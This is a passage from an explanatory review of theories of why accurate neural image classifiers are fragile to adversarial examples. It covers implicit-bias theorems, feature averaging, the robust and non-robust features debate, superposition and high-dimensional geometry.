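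The theorem assumes m training points in d dimensions, each of length √d. Let p be the largest inner product between two of them, ignoring its sign. (An inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and it is zero for points at right angles.) Then m must be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). For such data, Vardi and colleagues constructed a network that classifies every training point correctly, even after any perturbation smaller than a fixed fraction of √d. They then proved that, at every KKT point, a single vector z can change the network's classification of every training point. Subtracting z from any positive point gives a score of −1 or less, and adding it to any negative point gives a score of 1 or more.

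z points in the direction of the sum of the positive training points minus the sum of the negative ones. If each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d, z can stay the same length as d grows, while the constructed network tolerates larger and larger changes.

The proof first shows that every training point has a correct-side score of exactly 1. A point with a higher score would have λ = 0 and contribute nothing to the weights, so its score would have to come from other points' contributions. Since those points are nearly at right angles to it, at least one contribution would have to be very large. But the point making that contribution would then also score above 1, so its λ would be 0 and it would contribute nothing, which is a contradiction.

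Subtracting z from a positive training point does not increase the weighted sum entering any neuron with a positive outgoing weight, but it does increase the sum entering every neuron with a negative outgoing weight. Some of these negative neurons may start below their thresholds, where a small increase has no effect. Vardi and colleagues therefore split z into two parts. The first brings all the negative neurons up to their thresholds, and the second lowers the score by at least 2. The second part can be short because the negative neurons have to be strong enough to give the negative training points a score of −1.

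In experiments with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, the same direction worked on much larger training sets than the theorem allows, up to d^1.5 points, or about 31,600 when d is 1,000. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the lowest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of these points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

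The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks were fragile when there was nothing to generalise. The theorem does not require any relationship between inputs and labels either. On data like these, the bias towards KKT points is enough to produce fragility, but it could produce generalisation only if the data also had structure. The theorem concerns attacks on training points, whereas we usually want to know whether a network is robust on new ones.

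### Clustered data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) addressed both limitations in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by studying clustered data. Suppose a linear classifier has to separate k = 100 clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions, half labelled positive and half negative. The cluster centres μ_1, …, μ_100 are at right angles to each other and have length √d = 100, so any two are about 141 apart. Each data point is a centre plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so the noise also has a length of about 100.

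A simple way to classify these points is to add up the centres, each multiplied by its label, and use the result as the weight vector:

w = (1/d)(y_1 μ_1 + … + y_100 μ_100)

At any centre, this classifier's score is exactly +1 or −1, because the other 99 centres are at right angles to it and contribute nothing. The length of w is √(k/d) = 0.1, so the boundary is 1/0.1 = √(d/k) = 10 away from the centre.

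Random noise almost never carries a point across this boundary, although it is ten times as long as the distance from a centre to the boundary. Only its component towards the boundary matters, and that has a standard deviation of 1. This component would have to exceed ten standard deviations to cause a mistake, which has a probability below 1 in 10^23. The classifier therefore generalises almost perfectly. But a deliberate push of length 10 towards the boundary moves a centre onto it, and a push of length 13 makes the classifier mislabel more than 99.8% of noisy points.

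The push of length 10 moves the point 1 unit along each of the 100 centre directions. The point's position along its own centre direction falls from 100 to 99, and the 1-unit moves along the other 99 directions cancel the remaining 99. The point is then only 10 from its own centre. A classifier that chose the label of the nearest centre would tolerate pushes of up to about 71, half the distance between centres.

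Frei and colleagues proved that trained two-layer ReLU networks behave like the linear classifier here, although they could behave like the nearest-centre one. They allow the centres to be slightly correlated and assume a training set of at least k(ln d)² points, so that every cluster is likely to appear in it. They also assume that the set is not astronomically large, because some points from different clusters would then overlap. With high probability over the training set, the following hold for every KKT point, whatever the width of the network:

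- The network classifies nearly all new points correctly.
- If each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips the label of nearly all new points. Its direction is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones.

A robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per cluster, with incoming weights 4μ_j/d and a bias of −2, so that almost every input activates only the neuron for its own cluster. Making it misclassify an input takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

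The proof shows why accuracy and fragility occur together. At a KKT point, each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues showed that every cluster contributes a similar total amount to these sums. The network therefore responds strongly and in the right direction to a new point from any cluster, with little interference from the other clusters because their centres are nearly at right angles. But because every cluster contributes, small movements along any of the k centre directions also change the score, and an attacker can combine them all.

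This is much closer to a common-cause explanation than BenShmuel's argument, because it links both properties to the same conditions on the weights and derives those conditions from gradient flow. It also doesn't need a unique minimum. Two networks could converge to different KKT points, with different numbers of neurons and different decision boundaries, and still be vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction, because that direction depends only on the cluster centres and their labels. The theorem therefore predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between these networks, but not that the shortest route to the boundary will be the same in each.

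How much the theorem explains about generalisation is less clear. These clusters are easy to classify, since a single flat boundary separates nearly all the points. The robust network is accurate too, and so, when the noise is small, is the rule that copies the label of the nearest training point. Being at a KKT point is sufficient for accuracy on these data but not necessary. (Whether gradient descent is needed for generalisation at all is a separate question.)

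The theorem's numerical conditions are also hard to meet. They require k(q + 4σ√d ln d + 1) to be at most (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10, where q is the largest absolute inner product between two centres and σ is the noise in each coordinate. With 100 orthogonal centres and σ = 1, as in the example, the number of dimensions d must exceed eight billion. The conditions are only sufficient, though, and later experiments found the same behaviour with a few thousand dimensions or fewer.

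### Learning averages instead of clusters

The KKT results describe the limit of infinite training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient descent with a finite step size and a finite number of steps. It uses orthogonal clusters with unit noise, starts from very small random weights, and fixes the outgoing weights so that half the neurons count for the positive class and half for the negative.

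They proved that every positive neuron's incoming weights come to point towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron's towards the average of the negative ones. They call this feature averaging. The resulting network classifies nearly all new points correctly but has almost no robust accuracy against perturbations of size proportional to √(d/k). So a network doesn't have to be close to its infinite-time limit to have this weakness. The stronger conclusion requires stronger assumptions, including that d is at least of order k^10.

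The network averages the clusters because the two labels don't require it to distinguish them. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network to predict which of the k clusters each point belongs to. They then turned it into a two-class classifier by adding up the predicted probabilities for the positive clusters and subtracting those for the negative ones. They proved that each neuron in this network aligns with a single cluster centre. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate and resists perturbations of a size proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant.

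A network can fit the finer labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues also constructed a k-class network whose neurons mix each cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. It has a tiny training loss and nearly perfect accuracy, but it is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent could have reached this solution, but its implicit bias leads to a robust one when there are k labels. The same bias leads to a fragile solution when there are two, so it is misleading to describe it as a bias towards fragility in general.

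Their experiments on images are suggestive. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, on the two group labels and another on all ten labels. They then converted the second network's output to the same two-group decision and attacked both networks with l2 perturbations of increasing size. The networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

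In another experiment, they took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network, and trained only that network. With two labels, the weights aligned about equally with all five classes in a group. With ten labels, each set of weights aligned mainly with its own class. This fits the theory, but the pre-trained layers had already learned to separate the ten classes, so the new layers received unusually well-clustered inputs.

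Training with finer labels does not fully protect networks against adversarial examples on real images, since the MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled had learned from all ten digit labels. Supporters of feature averaging could reply that each digit or object class contains many smaller clusters, such as different ways of writing a 7, and that networks average those. This is plausible, but researchers would have to find the clusters before they could test it.

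### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Their polynomial ReLU raises the ordinary ReLU output to a power p and divides the result by ‖w‖^(p−1), where w is the neuron's incoming weight vector. For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and w, so p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron whose weight vector is at 60 degrees to the input gives a quarter of the ordinary output.

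The change affects which directions neurons learn. When the starting weights are very small, neurons first change direction and only later grow. Each one turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it. Ordinary ReLU weights these inputs equally, so a positive neuron tends to turn towards the average of the positive clusters. With p = 3, inputs at a smaller angle to the neuron get more weight, so it tends to turn towards a single cluster centre.

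A network that has learned the individual centres is hard to fool with many small changes. If the data in the 100-cluster example are rescaled so that each centre has length 1, the push of length 10 shrinks to 0.1 and moves a positive centre by 0.01 along each of the 100 centre directions. With p = 3, the neuron for the point's own cluster then gives 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, and the 50 negative neurons together give 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005. The score hardly changes, whereas the same push reduced the linear classifier's score to zero.

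In 2024, Min and Vidal had proved only part of this. They showed that the classifier built from individual centres is accurate and robust, and that the one built from averages is accurate but fragile. They conjectured that training reaches these classifiers, and supported this with a partial theorem about how neurons change direction during training and with experiments on synthetic data. They also trained networks to tell odd from even digits on MNIST. Robust accuracy rose with p, and accuracy on ordinary test images was slightly higher for p > 1 than for ordinary ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the explanation for the synthetic data does not fully account for the improvement on MNIST.

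A year later, Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for p > 2 on orthogonal clusters with little noise. (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, describes data made up of clusters like these.) They showed that gradient flow reaches a classifier close to the most robust one possible. They also showed that if the cluster centres have length 1, no classifier can reliably withstand l2 perturbations of size √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

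The proof uses the squared difference between score and label as the loss, instead of the logistic loss. It also requires the neurons to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, which does not happen with random starting weights in many dimensions. In experiments, training from random weights still reached the robust classifier.

These results weaken the common-cause claim, since changing a common cause should change both properties. Using finer labels or a different activation function stops the network from averaging clusters, which makes it much more robust on clustered data while it remains accurate. Averaging is therefore a cause of fragility on these data, but generalisation does not depend on it. Gradient descent's broader implicit bias could still be a common cause, since it is present in every case. But it produces accuracy in all of them and fragility in only some,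 so the fragility must depend on how the bias interacts with the labels and the architecture.

### A robust limit that takes very long to reach

The margin problem does not always favour fragile networks, even with ordinary ReLU. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and fixed outgoing weights of +1 and −1, trained on the point −1 with a negative label and the point +1 with a positive one. They proved that, once gradient flow has fitted both points, it always converges to the same direction, which puts the boundary at 0. This is the best boundary, at distance 1 from each point.

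Ordinary gradient descent has the same limit but approaches it very slowly. In the late stage of training, the boundary is at

x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2)

where w_1 and w_2 are the neurons' incoming weights and b_1 and b_2 are their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. For almost all starting weights that fit the data, the distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Roughly speaking, halving the distance means squaring the number of steps.

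Setting the biases to zero, a common way of starting training, makes this worse at first. It places the boundary at 0 in the runs that go on to fit the data, but training then moves the boundary away, and it returns only at the logarithmic rate. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, of which 2,368 fitted both points. They calculated that the numerator settles at 1 or more in about 10% of successful runs. In those runs, the denominator would have to reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position, which would take an impossible number of steps.

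They call the rate prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the best possible boundary, but the loss of robustness in their example is small. In a run where the numerator settles at 1, their update rules put the boundary less than 0.1 from the best position after a million steps at the step size they used, so the network would still resist changes of more than 0.9 out of a possible 1. Slow convergence alone does not make this network fragile the way image classifiers are.

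The result matters more as a reason for caution about limit theorems. If gradient descent can take this long to approach a robust limit, it may also take very long to approach the fragile limits that Frei and colleagues and Vardi and colleagues describe. To get close to a KKT point in their experiments, Vardi and colleagues used a growing step size and trained until the loss was below 10^−30, which is longer than anyone trains practical networks. The finite-time theorem of Li and colleagues partly addresses this concern, though only under their stricter assumptions.

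### From two layers to deep networks

The max-margin theorem itself covers deep networks, as long as they are homogeneous. Vardi notes that this condition excludes networks with biases beyond the first hidden layer and networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Many modern image networks, including ResNets, have skip connections, and their implicit bias is not well understood.

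The choice of optimiser also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two other widely used optimisers and defines the margin for a general norm, which need not be the ordinary length of the weight vector. The proofs by Frei and colleagues and Vardi and colleagues use the KKT conditions for ordinary length, so they do not automatically carry over to optimisers that favour weights that are small under a different norm. They also do not cover adversarial training, because it changes the loss.

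Even for a deep homogeneous network, knowing that training ends at a KKT point is not enough to determine whether that point is accurate or fragile. The proofs for two layers rely on writing each neuron's weights as a sum of training inputs. In a deeper network, later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as inputs, and these may not form nearly orthogonal clusters. The pre-trained CIFAR-10 network suggests that they sometimes do near the end of training, at least in the last layers. But an attacker changes pixels, and the theorems do not establish how small a change in pixels can produce a given change in a late layer.

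Some evidence suggests that extra depth does not remove the problem. Min and Vidal tested several models on synthetic data with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A four-layer ReLU network, a two-layer network with tanh activation and a linear classifier were all far from the best possible robustness. Only the polynomial ReLU network came close. Since the linear classifier also failed, the fragility on these data cannot be specific to ReLU networks or to networks with hidden layers.

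The size of the effect also depends on the number of clusters in the data, k. In the orthogonal example, the best classifier tolerates a perturbation of size √(d/2) and the averaging classifier tolerates one of size √(d/k), so averaging reduces robustness by a factor of √(k/2). With 100 clusters, the factor is about 7. The data would need about 20,000 clusters for averaging to make a network 100 times less robust than it could be. Natural images may well have that many distinguishable patterns, but the patterns are unlikely to be equally common, equally strong and orthogonal, and these differences could leave a network with quite different weaknesses.

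## The view that networks rely on useful but fragile patterns

On clustered data, each cluster provides a robust pattern, and a network becomes fragile because of how it combines these patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed fragility to the patterns themselves. They argued that ordinary image collections contain non-robust features, which predict the label well but are easy to reverse. Training rewards only correct predictions, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well.

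### What makes a feature useful or robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, shifted and scaled so that f(x) has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data source. Below, y is the correct label (+1 or −1), E is the average over the data source, and δ is any change the attacker is allowed to make.

- A feature is *ρ-useful* if E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.
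- It is *γ-robustly useful* if E[the lowest value of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.
- It is a *useful, non-robust feature* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but the second average is negative.

For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers. In the positive class, the first number has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. In the negative class, the means have the opposite sign. All the noise is independent and normally distributed. After scaling, the first number has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. If an attacker can change the input by up to 0.2 in l2 norm, these values fall to 0.57 and −0.89. The second number is therefore the more useful feature, but it is non-robust.

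The most accurate classifier for these data takes the sign of x_1 + 40x_2. It is right on 98.7% of new inputs, but its robust accuracy is only 9% for changes of size 0.2. A classifier that ignores x_2 is right on 84.1% of new inputs and has a robust accuracy of 78.8%. The large weight on x_2 both raises accuracy and puts the boundary close to the inputs, so good generalisation and adversarial examples share a cause here.

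Ilyas and colleagues analysed data with two normally distributed classes in any number of dimensions. They proved that, for a fixed total variance within each class, an attacker can increase the loss least when that variance is equal in every direction. In this model, fragility comes from a mismatch between the measure of distance that limits the attacker and the one that matters for telling the classes apart.

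### Two experiments with altered training images

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They recorded the activations of an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer for each training image. For each of these images, they then took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image whose activations it matched. Any pattern left over from the starting image should be useless for predicting this label, because the starting image was chosen at random.

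They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built another set of images from an ordinary network's responses. The table gives the results, with robust accuracy measured against l2 changes.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
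| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

With only the images changed, ordinary training produced a partly robust network. Accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Most of that fall probably came from rebuilding the images rather than from losing the non-robust features, because the control kept those features and lost nearly as much accuracy.

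In the second experiment, which Shamir and colleagues explained with dimples, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a target class. They then changed the image, by at most 0.5 in l2 distance, so that an ordinary network returned that class. They relabelled each changed image with its target class and trained a new network only on these images, which look mislabelled to a person. When they chose the targets at random, the new network correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The figure was 87.9% for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

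Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a problem with this version. A perturbation towards "dog" can also make an image's robust features slightly more dog-like, and with random targets nothing cancels this out. Goh trained a classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten robust linear features, and it got 23.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version without this problem, in which the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that relied on robust features would learn to call cats deer and would do worse than chance on ordinary images. Goh's robust features did so, with an accuracy of 6.81%. But the full networks reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet, so they must have learned mainly from the perturbations.

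That is strong evidence that the perturbations carry information about the classes, but weaker evidence that this information is a pattern in natural photographs, because on Shamir and colleagues' account the second network recovers the position of the first one's boundary. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered a similar suggestion, that the second network only copies the first. They pointed out that the experiment works across different architectures, so the second network cannot be copying weights. They argued that it must be copying features, and that if those features did not generalise, the second network would not either.

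### An explanation that doesn't need a shared minimum

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network generalises because its features predict the labels of new inputs, and it is fragile because small changes to an input can reverse some of those features. Adversarial examples transfer between networks because the features belong to the data source, and networks trained on separate samples from it tend to find the same ones. This explanation does not depend on how many minima there are or which one training reaches.

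On this view, adversarial examples should also transfer best between networks that use similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with next-class labels, whose perturbations they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images should have features most like the ResNet-50's, so adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 should fool them most often. Ilyas and colleagues found that they did, although they tested only five architectures.

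Ilyas and colleagues explain why a network that has found predictive patterns may be fragile, but not why training finds such patterns. They measure a feature's usefulness by averaging over the whole data source, so a useful feature predicts the labels of new inputs by definition. But a network can also fit its training data with patterns that hold nowhere else, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did with random labels.

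The data alone do not determine which features a network uses. In feature averaging, for example, a network combines robust patterns into a fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues accept this general point and say they never meant to blame adversarial examples on the dataset alone.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without using useful but fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more from different random starts. Each step of the attack pushed the target towards the wrong label and the other ten networks towards the correct one. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a newly trained network. The standard attack fooled the target 99.6% of the time,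 and 52.1% of its examples transferred.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. One trained on the non-transferring examples classified only 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class in the list. This second network had learned from the visible content of the images, not the perturbations.

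In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data have no fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness separates the two classes so well that a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then changed its classification of almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust. In this example, generalisation and fragility have different causes, because the predictive pattern is robust and the fragility comes from fitting wrong labels.

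Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. From any robust feature, one can construct another function that equals it on every input the source can produce but changes sharply very close to those inputs. Every data source therefore has non-robust features under the definition. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it doesn't account for the results of the next-class experiment. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing, which fits their explanation of transfer.

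In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts and compared the copies' average predictions for an image before and after the attack. To get a score, they divided the difference by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changes the copies' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means it exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

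| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most of the successes of very weak attacks, but almost none at 8/255, the usual benchmark size. The last column shows a training method designed to find flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. This method greatly reduced the share of bugs among weak attacks, but the average change needed to manipulate shared features was 0.013 per pixel, the same as in ordinary networks, compared with 0.051 in adversarially trained networks. Bugs and easily manipulated shared features therefore look like separate weaknesses, with flatness helping only against bugs.

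This measurement is partly circular. Crawford and colleagues count a perturbation as using features of the data if it affects networks trained from other random starts, so the shares cannot show that useful features cause examples to transfer. Any other weakness common to those networks would get the same score. Crawford and colleagues did, however, confirm Nakkiran's finding that networks learn much less from examples chosen not to transfer.

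They also tested networks trained on the supposedly robust images from the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. At a perturbation size of 8/255, one such network had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Less than 10% of the successful attacks were bugs, so the new network had apparently learned non-robust features again. Removing fragile patterns from the images is evidently much harder than the original result suggested.

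### Other ways of learning from the same images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained without labels. They used three training methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to respond alike to two altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, in which it learns to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, in which it learns to remove added noise. With each method, they trained a network on images that kept only the robust or only the non-robust features of a classifier trained with labels. They then used the labels to train a linear classifier on top of the network, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images.

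Across four learning methods, including ordinary training with labels, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features had a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary training but only 0.141 with diffusion. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

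Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. The transfer result supports this, but the low ratios do not show that the features are useless under the original definition, which requires only that they predict labels. Training without labels puts little pressure on a network to preserve a faint pattern, so the pattern may never reach the linear classifier. Networks trained by the other methods also have their own fragile patterns. When the team extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with them, while a network trained with labels reached only 18.7%.

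These results show that the data source does not fully explain transfer, because the learning task also affects which fragile patterns a network uses. They also show that a network can classify natural images accurately without the particular fragile patterns that ordinary classifiers rely on.

### Storing three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis attributes vulnerability to adversarial examples to how a network stores its features. A hidden layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap in small networks and found evidence linking it to adversarial examples.

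Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (−0.5, 0.87), v_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3, where a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its arrow. To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of this sum with the feature's arrow and applies ReLU. The inner product of two different arrows is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so all three readings are correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is 0.

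Packing three features into two dimensions is a good trade-off when the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.7%. A network that gave two of the features their own dimensions would have no room for the third, and would miss it in the 5% of inputs where it occurs. If all three features help to predict the label, packing them together should therefore make the network more accurate.

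Overlap between features causes interference, which an attacker can produce on purpose. Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 1. Raising features 2 and 3 by 0.3 each lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.7, although feature 1 hasn't changed. With more features, more of these side effects can add up. If 100 arrows are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, an l2 change of a given size can move one feature's inner product √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as far as it could without overlap. This increase is modest for a single layer, but Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit interference again at every layer.

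Adversarial examples can arise even if no single pattern is fragile in itself. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to its other features and fragile in a network that doesn't.

### The evidence from toy networks

Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence for superposition. One is a theoretical argument that interference could explain many known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they combine many unrelated features that overlap with the one under attack. Networks could learn from mislabelled adversarial examples because the perturbations consist of features that are useful elsewhere.

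Two more lines of evidence come from their toy networks, where overlap increased vulnerability and adversarial training reduced overlap. For one type of attack, the correlation between overlap and vulnerability was about 0.99. However, these networks are trained to reproduce their input rather than classify it, so "vulnerability" means how much a small change to the input increases their error. Vulnerability also depended on more than the amount of overlap. It dropped when features paired up in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining overlap would predict.

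*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained toy models store fewer features, and that the features they drop are non-robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The superposition account and the account of Ilyas and colleagues may therefore partly describe the same process, in which adversarial training frees up room by discarding fragile features.

Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classification task. Each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a middle layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. After an attack, researchers can recalculate the totals to check that the correct answer has not changed.

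They derived the best l2 attack from the network's weights. To change the classification from j to k, the attack changes each input in proportion to the inner product of that input's vector in the middle layer with w_k − w_j, where w_j and w_k are the readout directions for the two classes. Attacks found by a standard search were close to this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial example at any size they tried.

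The same task gives a clear explanation of transfer. With seven classes and two dimensions, the class arrows point in different directions around a circle, and an attack depends on which arrows are close together. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and measured how often attacks on one fooled another:

| How the inputs occur together | Arrangement of arrows across networks | Transfer |
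|---|---|---|
| Classes next to each other in a fixed circular order tend to be active together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |
| Classes are active in fixed pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
| All inputs are independent | Highly variable | 5% |

Rotating all the arrows together changes the weights but not the angles between the arrows, so the best attack stays the same. This is another case in which networks with different weights share a weakness. On the independent data, however, networks that had learned the same task shared almost no weaknesses. Learning the task well is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer, because the data must also lead separate networks to the same arrangement.

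### The evidence from image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis's fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage of a network from about 126 to 351.

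Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition makes these networks fragile. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that untested factors could affect reconstruction quality, which limits its use as evidence about the number of features or their interference. For example, adversarial training might make a layer's activity easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition. Adversarial training also may not always have the predicted effect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which also uses sparse autoencoders, reports that networks with ample capacity for a simple task expand their features to become robust.

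Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition more directly by training vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they compared how far the pixel changes pushed the network towards each class with the push they expected from the overlap between class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which would match automatically. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks trained from different random starts also developed similar patterns of overlap, which partly followed visual similarity, with cats close to dogs.

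The effect also appears in vision transformers without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, until the network's features effectively occupied 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap therefore seems to influence the direction of attacks on real classifiers, at least when the last layers are compressed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

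It is much less clear whether superposition also explains generalisation. A shortage of dimensions could in principle cause both generalisation and adversarial examples, because it would lead a network to pack in more useful features and make them interfere. But in the toy classification task, a network with enough dimensions can calculate every total exactly, so it can be accurate without superposition. In that task, accuracy and fragility are linked only when the network has too few dimensions.

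In the vision transformers, narrowing the layer from ten dimensions to two increased the overlap but lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. ResNet-50 networks kept more of their accuracy. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. More overlap changed which attacks worked but did not make these classifiers more accurate or clearly more fragile. But the narrow layer affects only the end of the network, so superposition in earlier layers could still matter for both accuracy and robustness.

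## The view that fragility comes from high-dimensional geometry, not from learning

Almost any classifier of inputs with thousands of dimensions may be fragile, regardless of what it learns or how it learns it. A classifier is accurate if it gets few inputs wrong, but it is still fragile if a typical input is close to one of those errors. In a space with many dimensions, errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input. If this is why accurate networks have adversarial examples, there is no need to look for a cause of both accuracy and fragility.

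### How a few errors can be close to most inputs

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier is wrong only on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, the cap extends 11.5 degrees from the pole, so a point on the equator is 78.5 degrees from the nearest error.

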